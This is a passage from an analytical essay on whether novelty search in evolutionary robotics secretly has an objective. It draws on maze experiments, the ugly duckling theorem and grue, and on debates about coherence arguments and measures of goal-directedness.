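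*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, by the same group, argues that if nobody knows which behaviours will be useful, sampling them as evenly as possible minimises the average time needed to find a useful one. In the four-outcome example, if the useful outcome is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, uniform draws take four tries on average to find it. Draws with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 take 5.2, because they lose more time when the useful outcome is D than they save when it is A. Both searches have the same average chance of success per try, as conservation of bias requires, but one is faster on average, so conservation doesn't make all biases equally good. But the argument for even sampling depends on usefulness being spread evenly over whichever behaviours the experimenter chose to record.

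### When novelty search falls short of uniform

The claim is about the long run, and a real search may end long before then. Early in a search, most candidates still behave much like their first ancestors. The claim also requires the range of reachable behaviours to be bounded, because no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range, such as positions along an endless corridor.

Mutation must also be able to move the population from one region to another. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests that mutation may fail to do this when solutions are fragile, as in two-legged walking or mazes with narrow corridors. *Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin and colleagues, 2021) found that how diversity-seeking algorithms explore depends on whether similar genotypes lead to similar outcomes. If they do, the algorithms tend to explore like motion-planning algorithms, which find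 routes for robots. Otherwise, performance depends strongly on details such as which candidates the algorithm discards.

Novelty search can fail even in a space as simple as the spiral. Salehi and colleagues ran it without an archive for 1,000 generations, with 20 runs for each combination of the two codes and two measures of difference, straight-line distance and distance along the curve. The search covered the whole spiral only when both the code and the measure used distance along the curve. With angles as the code, it stayed near the outer edge under either measure.

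An archive could correct this. With angles and straight-line distance, a search with an unlimited archive spread outwards, came back towards the centre and repeated this in smaller and smaller swings until it had covered the spiral. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 members failed, and consistent success needed more than 1,000. Salehi and colleagues conclude that exploration with an unlimited archive eventually becomes unbiased, because the typical change from parent to offspring shrinks towards zero. But this shows only that the population has stopped drifting inwards or outwards. The search could still spend more time on some parts of the curve than on others of equal length.

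*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* offers some indirect support. For the maze, the experimenters divided the floor into 2,500 cells, generated 5,000 mutated copies of each network and recorded where each copy's robot stopped. The offspring of populations produced by novelty search reached more cells, and spread more evenly over them, than the offspring of populations whose parents were picked at random. However, the measure of evenness ignores cells that no offspring reached, so offspring spread evenly over ten cells would get a perfect score. The measure also describes what a population could produce next, rather than everything the search has tried. These results show that novelty search comes closer to uniform than random selection of parents does, but they don't show that it is uniform.

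Random selection of parents isn't uniform sampling either. In these experiments it tended to produce individuals whose offspring stayed in a small part of the space. So when Lehman and Stanley's novelty search solved more mazes than random selection, it wasn't being compared with uniform sampling, the baseline in the definition of bias. Measuring novelty search's bias over networks would require a uniform distribution over them, and if networks can keep growing, no such distribution exists unless someone limits their size.

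### What survives of premise (1)

A restricted form of premise (1) is true by definition. If a search picks from a target more often per try than a stated reference distribution would, it is biased towards that target relative to that distribution. This doesn't imply that the search has a built-in preference for the target, since accurate notes or examples can produce the same higher rate. It also doesn't cover a search that beats chance only by not repeating itself, unless each whole run counts as one outcome.

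Suppose a maze has 100 stopping places, one of which is the exit, and only one network in 10,000 steers its robot there. If a novelty search eventually spreads its tries evenly over the stopping places, 1% of its robots reach the exit, which is 100 times the rate for networks picked at random. The search's bias towards the exit is +0.0099 relative to picking networks at random, and zero relative to picking stopping places at random.

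The search does then favour the exit. But relative to the share of networks that reach each place, it favours the exit exactly as much as any other place that only one network in 10,000 reaches.

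## Why novelty depends on a choice of what counts as similar

Whether a search spreads its tries evenly depends on what the experimenter chooses to record about each robot, such as where it stopped or how much energy it used. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that counting every respect in which two robots can differ makes every robot equally different from every other, so the experimenter can't avoid the choice by recording everything.

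### The ugly duckling theorem

Suppose three robots have run in a maze. A and B stopped side by side in a dead end, and C reached the exit. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a robot, such as "stopped in the dead end". Watanabe's count treats two predicates as the same if they are true of the same robots, so "stopped in the dead end" and "missed the exit" are one predicate here. Three robots then allow 2³ = 8 predicates:

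| Predicate is true of | A and B differ | A and C differ | B and C differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | No | No | No |
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | Yes | No | Yes |
| B and C | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three | No | No | No |
| **Total differences** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

A is as different from its neighbour in the dead end as from the robot at the exit. Each pair also shares two predicates, one true of only that pair and one true of all three robots.

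The same thing happens with any number of robots. With n robots, a predicate that is true of two given robots can include or exclude each of the others, so there are 2^(n − 2) such predicates, whichever two robots are chosen. Any two robots also differ on 2^(n − 1) predicates. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

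If novelty search used this count as its measure of difference, every robot in the example would have a novelty score of 4. A robot could score lower only if it matched an earlier robot on every predicate. The search would therefore avoid exact duplicates and otherwise choose parents at random.

The theorem doesn't show that all comparisons are arbitrary. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls it absurd to conclude that any two things resemble each other equally, and asks which of the proof's assumptions to reject. One option is to question what the proof assumes about infinity, but that doesn't help much when a program compares a finite number of robots. Another is to hold that only some predicates pick out real properties. A third is to deny that resemblance depends on the number of shared properties, for example by giving some properties more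 weight.

Weights solve the problem in the maze. If "stopped in the dead end" and "reached the exit" each count five times as much as any other predicate, A and B still differ by 4, but each now differs from C by 12. C becomes the most novel robot, but only because somebody decided those two predicates matter most.

### Grue and natural predicates

Giving more weight to simple predicates is difficult because which predicates look simple depends on the vocabulary you start with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s. He defined "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Grue looks more complicated than green, but someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define "green" as "grue if examined before that time, and otherwise bleen", which is just as long. In *Epistemological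 Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity, arising from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

Predicates like these can reverse a judgement of novelty. A robot is "norsouth" if it stops in the north of the maze before noon or in the south after noon. Suppose every robot in the morning stops in the north, so all of them are norsouth. In the afternoon, one robot stops in the north and another in the south. The southern robot is new if the experimenter records north and south, but if the experimenter records only whether robots are norsouth, the northern robot is new because it is the first that isn't. Novelty search would then breed from the northern robot, even though every morning robot also stopped in the north.

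The usual reply is that some predicates are more natural than others. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a predicate is more natural the shorter its definition is in terms of fundamental properties and relations, rather than in a speaker's own vocabulary. Position is then more natural than norsouth, because a definition of norsouth has to include both position and time. This is a good reason not to use norsouth in an experiment. But position, energy used and direction of travel are all natural enough, and they group robots differently, so an experimenter who accepts Lewis's reply still has to choose among them.

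The most ambitious escape is to let compression decide what counts as similar. Lehman and Stanley mention a universal distance of this kind, which Faustino Gomez proposed in 2009. The idea is that two records are alike if a short program can turn either one into the other. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|y) the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. A common version of the distance is

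max(K(x|y), K(y|x)) / max(K(x), K(y))

This escapes the ugly duckling theorem because it gives more weight to similarities that are short to describe. However, the length of a description depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long records but can change which of several short records are closest. No program can calculate K for every record, so people use an ordinary file compressor instead, which finds only the kinds of pattern it was designed to find. The distance can also be useless for the task. Suppose one robot makes a long, irregular series of turns and another makes the mirror image. A tiny program can convert one record into the other by swapping left and right, so the two robots count as nearly identical even if they stop at opposite ends of the maze. Recording positions instead of turns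 might fix this, but then the experimenter is choosing features again.

### What the maze experiments isolate

Lehman and Stanley admit that their novelty measure "biases the search in a fundamentally different way", but this does not show where the bias lies. Their 2011 experiments help to locate it because they changed the selection rule, the maze walls and the behaviour description separately. In the hard maze, a run could test up to 250,000 robots and succeeded if one stopped within five units of the exit.

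| Maze | Selection favours | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | New stopping places | 39 of 40 |
| Hard | Nearness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Hard | Nothing (random parents) | 4 of 40 |
| Hard | New distances from the exit | 11 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | New stopping places | 5 of 100 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | Nearness to the exit | 2 of 100 |

The runs with random parents used the same maze, sensors and networks as the others, so any guidance from these accounted for about four successes in 40 runs. It accounted for more in an easier maze, where random selection succeeded in 21 of 40 runs. Novelty search and the search that rewarded nearness to the goal both solved that maze every time, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for the other.

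Novelty search no longer did significantly better than the distance-based search once two of the maze's outer walls were removed. A robot that gets outside can stop somewhere new just by setting off at a slightly different angle, without learning to get around walls. In a closed maze, the places that are easy to reach run out, and a robot has to steer better to reach a new one.

Gomes and colleagues estimated that a robot heading for the exit never needs to cross about 30% of the reachable floor in their version of the hard maze, compared with 99.5% in an open maze. Because the other 70% of the hard maze is useful, a robot that reaches a new place there has often made progress, even though progress isn't rewarded. A critic can fairly say that the enclosure partly substitutes for a fitness function. But it would help in a similar way if the exit were in another remote corner, so it doesn't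 guide the robot towards one particular place.

The runs that looked for new distances from the exit are the most informative. The novelty score and the fitness function here used the same single number for each robot, so the only difference was whether selection favoured unusual values or good ones. Favouring unusual values raised the successes from 3 to 11. (Lehman and Stanley compare the 11 with four successes for the fitness-based search, but they had earlier reported three, and four was their result for random selection. Using the right figure makes the gain slightly larger.)

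Describing each robot by where it stopped, instead of by its distance from the exit, then raised the successes from 11 to 39. Most of the improvement over the fitness-based search therefore appeared only when the description changed. If many robots have already stopped in a dead end 5 metres from the exit, a search that describes robots by distance treats a robot 5 metres away on the correct route as similar to them and may discard it.

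This supports the critics' view that the description matters a great deal. It doesn't support the idea that novelty search succeeds because its description contains the target, since the description that did worse, distance from the exit, does contain the target.

Lehman and Stanley also changed how much detail the description contained. In the most detailed version, they recorded the robot's position 200 times during its run, which gave 400 numbers instead of two. This caused no significant loss of performance. They also laid grids over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tested 24 grids, the coarsest two squares by two, with 40 runs for each. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The search was slowest with the four-by-four grid, which allowed only 16 distinct behaviours. It took 117,107 evaluations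 on average, about three times as many as with the original description.

The search therefore didn't need a finely tuned description of each robot's position. Even on a coarse grid, robots far apart in the maze counted as different, but they sometimes counted as similar when described by their distance from the exit.

### Trying simple networks first

It is surprising that 400 numbers worked as well as two, because a robot can take so many paths through a maze that a search for new ones could spend forever on small variations. Lehman and Stanley suggest that NEAT prevents this by starting with small networks. Chaotic wandering generally requires a large network, so the search finds orderly paths first, such as following a wall or turning at each obstacle.

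If this is right, some of the bias comes from the networks rather than the novelty measure. Lehman and Stanley defend the order from simple to complex by appealing to Occam's razor. This order is an inductive bias that suits mazes with regular walls but would be a poor fit for a task that only a large, irregular network could solve.

NEAT does not seem to be essential to novelty search. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced their maze results in 2009 with networks that began with random layouts instead of minimal ones. Gomes and colleagues compared NEAT with a simpler algorithm that adjusted 232 connection weights in a network of fixed shape. Across six mazes, novelty search did about equally well with either algorithm once each had a suitable mutation rate, though the experimenters had to find a good network shape for the simpler one. But they described behaviour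 only by where the robot stopped, so they didn't test whether NEAT is what makes a 400-number description of behaviour manageable.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) offer another explanation in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*: the extra numbers may add little information. If a robot's position halfway through its run largely determines where it stops, two robots that stop in the same place will usually have taken similar paths. Recording the whole path then hardly changes which robots count as similar.

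Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this in several mazes by comparing descriptions of a robot that used one recorded position with descriptions that used eight, with 70 runs for each version. In the hard maze, the positions were highly correlated and the two descriptions performed about equally. In the medium maze, the correlation was lower and the single position did better, as they had predicted. But in a star-shaped maze, where the correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium one, the single position did substantially worse, a result they call puzzling. Many robots there got stuck in the same narrow corridors after taking different routes, and Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the route affected what a robot's descendants could do. Their findings don't rule out Lehman and Stanley's explanation, but they show that a longer description can help, hurt or make no difference, depending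 on the maze.

### Which candidates should count as alike

Kistemaker and Whiteson also propose a general rule that two candidates should count as alike if their descendants have similar prospects. To make this precise, they define a candidate's descendant fitness probability as the chance that a descendant will have a given fitness after a given number of generations of mutation. If two candidates have the same chances at every generation, exploring from both is redundant. If their chances differ greatly, treating them as the same may make the search discard the better one.

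They tested the rule on a 100-by-100 grid. Each candidate begins in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and mutation moves a candidate up to three cells in each direction. When each candidate was described by its cell, novelty search took an average of 63,440 evaluations to reach the goal.

They then halved the number of behaviours by folding the grid along a diagonal and treating cells that landed on each other as identical. Folding along the diagonal that joins the start to the goal matched each cell with one equally far from the goal, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal matched the start with the goal, so a candidate that reached the goal looked identical to one that ended at the start, and only six of 70 runs succeeded. Both folds leave the same number of behaviours, so the difference comes entirely from which cells the description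 treats as alike.

Irrelevant features also made the search fail more often. In another version, each candidate consisted of four points on the grid, but only one of them had to reach the goal. When the description included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million evaluations. With three points, 21 failed. The search spent much of its time on differences unrelated to the goal.

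Further runs help to explain why Lehman and Stanley's coarse grid slowed the search. Kistemaker and Whiteson grouped neighbouring cells into square blocks and treated each block as one behaviour. With mutations of up to three cells, the search became much slower when the block width rose from two cells to five. With mutations of up to 12 cells, this happened only when the width rose from 10 to 20. All candidates inside a block count as the same behaviour, so the search moves among them at random until a mutation carries one across the edge.

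Kistemaker and Whiteson see an irony in these results, because novelty search is supposed to be independent of fitness but needs prior knowledge closely connected to it. They add that finding a good description may in general be as hard as solving the original problem. However, they point out that the experimenter has to know only which features affect fitness, not how. Someone who records where a robot stops in a maze has to know that location matters, but needn't know that the robot must first move away from the exit. The folded grid required more knowledge, because choosing the right diagonal took some idea of where the goal was.

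### Descriptions aligned with the goal

Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, studied algorithms designed to collect many different behaviours and a good example of each. They found that performance depends on how well the behaviour description is aligned with quality. A description is aligned if finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones.

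The maze in that study was easy, so Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, added two much harder ones. They compared two ways of describing a robot's behaviour. The first recorded where the robot stopped. The second divided its run into five equal periods and recorded whether it mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. The second description allows 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours, and a robot could show any of them without reaching the exit.

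They ran each method 20 times on each maze, with a million evaluations per run in the harder mazes. Every method that used stopping places, alone or together with directions, made significantly more progress towards the exit than a search that rewarded nearness to it, while every method that used only directions made significantly less. In the hardest maze, only one of the direction-only methods found the exit, in two of its 20 runs. These methods did worse even though most of them also rewarded nearness to the exit among robots with similar behaviour.

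Direction of travel is a natural thing to record about a robot, so Lewis's reply to Goodman gives no reason to avoid it. The result also limits what Lehman and Stanley's work can show. Novelty search beat the distance-based search using a description under which new behaviour often meant progress through the maze, so its success doesn't show that novelty is better than nearness in general.

Alignment doesn't fully explain why some descriptions of behaviour work better than others. *Quality Diversity* gives two signs of an aligned description: each behaviour goes with a narrow range of fitness, and neighbouring behaviours have similar best fitness. Distance from the exit has both properties perfectly, because it is the fitness function. Yet in Lehman and Stanley's experiments it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 for stopping places. A description can match the goal exactly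 and still hide the steps that lead to it. *Quality Diversity* also suggests testing a description by checking whether novelty search with it beats fitness-based search. That is useful advice, but alignment can't explain success if success is how we test for alignment.

### General and learned descriptions

*Agent Spaces* objects that the results of novelty search depend on "the beliefs of the practitioner", and that this makes it almost impossible to separate the merits of the algorithm from those of the person who set it up. Even supporters of novelty search find it difficult to choose how to describe behaviour, which Woolley and Stanley (2013) call "the most challenging aspect of novelty search" in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*.

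*Agent Spaces* considers a more general description, which it calls primitive behaviour. It lists what an agent would do in each of a fixed set of situations. The distance between agents a and b is

d(a, b) = Σ w(s) · d(a(s), b(s))

where the sum runs over the situations s, a(s) and b(s) are the two agents' actions in that situation, and w(s) is the situation's weight. With a suitable set of situations, this contains all the information needed to work out any other description of how the agents behave.

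But a description can contain all the information and still group agents badly. Suppose an experimenter gives ten situations equal weight. Two robots differ only in what they do at the first junction in the maze, and they end up at opposite ends. Another two differ in nine situations that seldom arise, and they stop in the same place. Primitive behaviour treats the second pair as nine times as different as the first. To correct this, somebody has to give the junction more weight, and *Agent Spaces* acknowledges that the choice of situations and weights remains somewhat subjective.

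Other researchers have tried to remove the experimenter's role in choosing a measure of similarity. Earlier experimenters with groups of robots had to design a new measure for each task, so Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, proposed measures that could work for many tasks. Such measures often use a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. They require less knowledge of the task, but they depend on which sensors the robot has.

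A computer can also learn the behaviour description. One common method trains a neural network to reduce each robot's record to a few numbers from which it can rebuild the record as accurately as possible, and those numbers serve as the description. This can be an improvement, since the network may find regularities that the experimenter hadn't noticed, and it can update the description as the search discovers new behaviour.

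The network still has to discard some information, and it keeps whatever reduces its errors most. Suppose robots stop at points spread evenly over a corridor 100 metres long and 2 metres wide, and a simple linear network can keep only one number for each robot. It will keep the position along the corridor, because discarding that would cause much larger errors. If the experimenter records the position across the corridor in centimetres and the position along it in metres, the numbers for position across will range over 200 and those for position along over only 100, so the network will keep the position across instead. Two robots that stop at opposite ends of the corridor, but at the same distance from the left wall, will then count as the same, although their behaviour has not changed. What counts as similar now depends on the units of measurement and the rule for scoring errors, where the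 choice is easier to overlook.

*Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, by Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, replaces hand-designed features, which depend on the people who design them, with a description learned from records of evolution on several training tasks. The description steers later searches towards the kinds of behaviour that succeeded before, and nobody has to specify which features matter. But success on the training tasks shapes the description, so it is closer to an objective than a list of stopping places is. It should help with new tasks to the extent that they resemble the training tasks. Researchers who use a large pretrained model to judge novelty likewise rely on preferences the model acquired in training.

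People can also supply the preferences during the search. Woolley and Stanley let users pick promising robots and start short novelty searches from them. This combined method was three to four times more efficient than pure novelty search in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. Evidently, measuring novelty only by where robots stopped left out much useful knowledge about how to get through a maze.

### Who the results favour

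The critics are right that novelty search needs a prior decision about what counts as similar, and that this decision can determine whether the search succeeds. The two folds of the grid are the clearest evidence, because both used the same search algorithm and had the same number of behaviours. The poor results with directions are further evidence from a more realistic task. It would therefore be misleading to credit the success in the hard maze to novelty alone.

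The results give less support to the criticism that novelty search is just a disguised search for the exit. When selection used only distance from the exit, favouring unusual distances still worked better than favouring short ones, so the selection rule itself matters. Novelty search worked best with a description that left out the exit. Lehman and Stanley did choose to describe behaviour by stopping place because they knew the task was to reach a place, but that knowledge would be equally useful for reaching almost any other place in the maze. The same description also worked in their later experiment on 360 mazes with exits in random places.

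## Telling a narrow bias from a broad one

Premise (2) of the stronger argument is that favouring outcomes amounts to having an objective. Any behaviour maximises some function, and the easiest defence of the premise relies on this fact. But the same reasoning would also give an objective to a stone falling off a shelf.

### An objective for every run

Let h* be the complete record of what a process did, from its first step to its last. Define a function U that gives a number to every possible record h:

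U(h) = 1 if h is h*, and 0 otherwise

No record can score more than 1, and h* scores 1, so what the process did maximises U. The proof uses no information about the process, so it applies to a novelty search, a distance-driven search and the stone.

If a process involves chance, it may not maximise, on average, a function built from one of its runs. Suppose a program draws two outcomes at random from a list of 16, which allows 16 × 16 = 256 runs. Whichever run occurs maximises the function built from it, but the program had only one chance in 256 of producing that run, so it doesn't maximise the function on average. A function that gives every run the same score avoids this problem, because every process maximises its average.

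So if having a hidden objective only means maximising some function of the whole run, everything has one. Claiming that the program has a hidden objective in this sense also gives us no information about what happened, because the claim is compatible with all 256 possible runs. The claim that the program always picks outcome 7 is compatible with only one run, and the claim that it never picks the same outcome twice is compatible with 240.

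Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a similar construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) to dispute the last step of an argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a very intelligent system would make no exploitable mistakes, so it would look like a maximiser of expected utility, and so it would pursue goals in ways that could be dangerous. Shah's utility function gives a point for every action the system would in fact take in the circumstances, so the system always gets the highest possible score. A robot that constantly twitches gets full marks, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", though neither seems to have a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point with a function that rates the actual history above every other. Grace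 (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah, but uses "goal-directed" more narrowly, to mean consistently making "certain favored outcomes more likely".

One way to give the charge some content is to limit what the function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* points out that the trivial construction works only if the function can reward earlier steps as well as the final state. Suppose a robot goes to the kitchen instead of the garden when it enters a house by the north door, and does the reverse when it enters by the south door. If only its final location counts, the function must score the kitchen higher to favour the first choice and the garden higher to favour the second. A function that scores them equally fits both choices, but it would also fit any other choices between them.

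This restriction would make it too easy to conclude that novelty search has no objective, because no fixed score for final positions can capture what is new. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) studies objectives that depend on the agent's own state. As an example, he proposes an agent drawn to results better than it expects. If the end of a maze is worth 10 and the agent expects 4, the attraction is 6. Once the agent has learned to expect 10, the attraction is zero and it looks for another goal, whereas an ordinary reward-maximiser would stay at the end or repeat the route.

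Gershman notes that one can always rewrite such an arrangement as an ordinary fixed objective by counting the agent's state as part of its situation. For a novelty search over 16 outcomes, the situation is the set of outcomes it has already visited. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such sets, and pairing each with the 16 possible next picks gives about a million cases. A single rule covers them all by scoring 1 if the next pick is not in the set and 0 if it is. This objective is fixed and nontrivial, because anyone can state it before the run begins and a search can fail to maximise it.

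### Goals that predict behaviour

U can't help predict the run, because nobody can write it down until the run is over. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, proposes a test based on prediction, in which a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. To predict the twitching robot, a program only has to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world and worked out which movements best served the robot's supposed goal would be longer and no more accurate. But for a chess program, asking which move would help it win is much quicker than working through its code by hand.

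Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. The reply had already conceded that efficient prediction depends on who is predicting. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, avoid part of this problem by replacing the person with a calculation. They compare two kinds of description:

- A device description is a list of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right".
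- An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best available moves towards it.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as something with a goal. Saying it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, is a huge list of numbers when described as a device, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

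The calculation averages the predictions of many descriptions of each kind. Let M_d be the probability that the device descriptions together give to the observed moves, and M_g the probability that the agent descriptions give to them. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed only the balloons as goals. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction, and each unit lower means the prediction gave the observed moves about 2.7 times the probability.

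| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Changed goals midway, if goals can't change | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changed goals midway, if goals can change | 64.5 | 30.3 |

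When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions made its moves about 940 times as likely as the device descriptions did. But the method must choose between the two kinds of description even when both are bad. It gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, although guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better than either kind scores.

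The last two rows matter most for novelty search. The moves are the same in both, but the classification changes with the goals the observer considers. An observer who allows only fixed places as goals would probably classify an explorer as a device, because it keeps leaving the places it reaches. Adding "go somewhere you haven't been" to the list of goals could reverse that classification.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly behaviour points to a particular goal. They first work out how a system pursuing the suspected goal would behave at every level of competence, from useless to perfect. At each level, they assume that it is otherwise as random as possible. They then take the level that best predicts the actual behaviour and compare it with blind guessing:

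score = average of Σ [log(probability the model gave to the action taken) − log(1/number of possible actions)]

The sum covers all the decisions in a run. Suppose a mouse can run towards some cheese or away from it, and it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the model's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while blind guessing averages −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, so the measure needs a minus sign to distinguish pursuit from avoidance, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

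They leave the system's own actions out of the goal, because otherwise any system whose actions involve no chance would get the highest possible score for doing whatever it does. The twitching robot gets a perfect score if the goal can be about its twitches, but not if the goal must be about something its twitches affect only by accident.

In one experiment, they enlarged the goal area in a small grid world and calculated the best behaviour for each size. The score for the intended goal fell as the area grew, because more behaviours would have succeeded by accident. But when the program could choose the goal that best fit the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the system headed for the nearest part of the area and a narrower goal described that better. So broad goals are harder to detect from success alone, and a critic who names too broad a goal may miss a narrower one.

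### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. It would behave the same without the craving. Because the stone has only one possible action, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it a score of log 1 = 0. They read zero as meaning that the behaviour contains no evidence of a goal, and on that reading the score is reasonable. It doesn't show that the stone has no goal, just as a score of zero wouldn't show that a maze robot with a broken motor has none.

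Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how detailed a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Comparing predictions can settle some of these questions. A search that always picks outcome 7 from a list of 16 also always picks an odd number. But the goal "7" gives each pick a probability of 1, while "an odd number" gives it only 1/8, so the narrower goal predicts better. A record that ends on Monday, however, can't distinguish "7" from "7 until Tuesday, then 8". As with grue, only a prior preference for simpler descriptions could do that.

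Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The experiment shows only that these classifiers failed on raw weights, which is weaker than Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that networks don't encode goals directly. Novelty search is easier to inspect because its scoring rule is written in its code, but we can't tell from the code how narrow a set of outcomes that rule will produce in a given maze.

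### Strength and correctness

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Paul Utgoff distinguished the strength of a learner's bias from its correctness. A bias is strong if it leaves the learner few hypotheses to choose from, and weak if it leaves many. It is correct if the right hypothesis is among those it leaves.

In the mushroom example, there are 16 possible rules about which kinds are poisonous. A learner that assumes poison depends on a single feature has four rules left, in which the poisonous mushrooms are the red, the brown, the spotted or the plain ones. A learner that assumes exactly one kind is poisonous also has four. These two biases are equally strong, but no rule is on both lists, so at most one bias is correct. A learner that keeps all 16 rules has the weakest possible bias, which is always correct but doesn't help with kinds of mushroom the learner hasn't seen.

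The fewer outcomes a search can reach, the stronger its bias. The bias is correct if the target is one of those outcomes. Reaching the exit shows that a search's bias was correct for that exit, but not that it was strong. If a search can reach 15 of 16 places, its bias would have been correct for almost any exit, so its success is no sign that somebody aimed it. If it can reach only one place, and that place is the exit, a critic has good reason to suspect that the designer used knowledge of the exit.

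### Exclusion and preference

Utgoff measures the strength of a bias only by how many hypotheses it rules out. But a search that can reach every outcome can still produce some of them very rarely. A search excludes an outcome if the probability of producing it is zero however long the search runs. If an outcome is possible but less probable than others, the search has a preference against it, which machine-learning researchers often call a soft bias.

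If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of reaching the exit, the search takes 1,000 tries on average, and a faster computer can make up for the poor odds. If the search excludes the exit, more computing power doesn't help. In Kistemaker and Whiteson's experiment, six of 70 runs reached the goal with the worse fold of the grid, so this description made the goal much harder to reach but didn't exclude it.

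*The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* (Lauw, Macias and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on how strongly a search can favour one outcome without disfavouring others. It measures bias relative to uniform sampling, as Montañez and colleagues do. With 16 outcomes, the largest bias towards any single outcome is at most 15 times the size of the largest bias against one. If every outcome keeps a chance of at least 1 in 32, no bias against an outcome can exceed 1/32. The largest possible bias towards an outcome is then 15/32, so the search can't produce any outcome more than 17/32, or 53%, of the time. Guaranteeing every outcome a reasonable chance therefore limits how strongly the search can favour any one of them.

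Experiments can measure a search's preferences more easily than they can prove that it excludes an outcome. Lauw and colleagues show that when a bias is estimated from n sampled situations the search might face, the chance of being off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). So 738 samples are enough to estimate a bias to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But an outcome that never appears in 738 independent tries could still have a probability of up to about 0.4%. To show that the outcome is excluded, a critic needs an argument about how the search works, such as that a wall has no gap in it or that a network is too small to produce the behaviour.

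### The trade-off between bias and spread

Lauw and colleagues also measure how widely a search spreads its picks, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the average probability of picking outcome x. If all outcomes are equally likely, H is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. That is 4 bits for 16 outcomes, and 0 if the search always produces the same outcome. They prove that strong bias towards any target limits this spread:

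H ≤ log₂|Ω| − 2 · bias²

where |Ω| is the number of outcomes. This simple limit can be very loose. Lauw and colleagues also give an exact range, which for a target of one outcome among 16 works out as follows:

| Chance of hitting the target per try | Bias | Possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/16 | 0 to 3.91 bits |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0.34 to 4 bits |
| 1/2 | +7/16 | 1 to 2.95 bits |
| 1 | +15/16 | 0 bits |

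For the last row, the simple formula gives an upper limit of 2.24 bits, although a search that always produces one outcome has no spread.

As the second row shows, defenders of novelty search should be careful, because a search with no bias towards the exit can still be extremely narrow. If it reaches the exit one time in 16 and spends all its other tries in one dead end, its entropy is only 0.34 bits. Critics should be just as careful with large biases. A search that always lands in a particular half of the list has a bias of +0.5 towards that half, but can still have an entropy of 3 bits out of 4.

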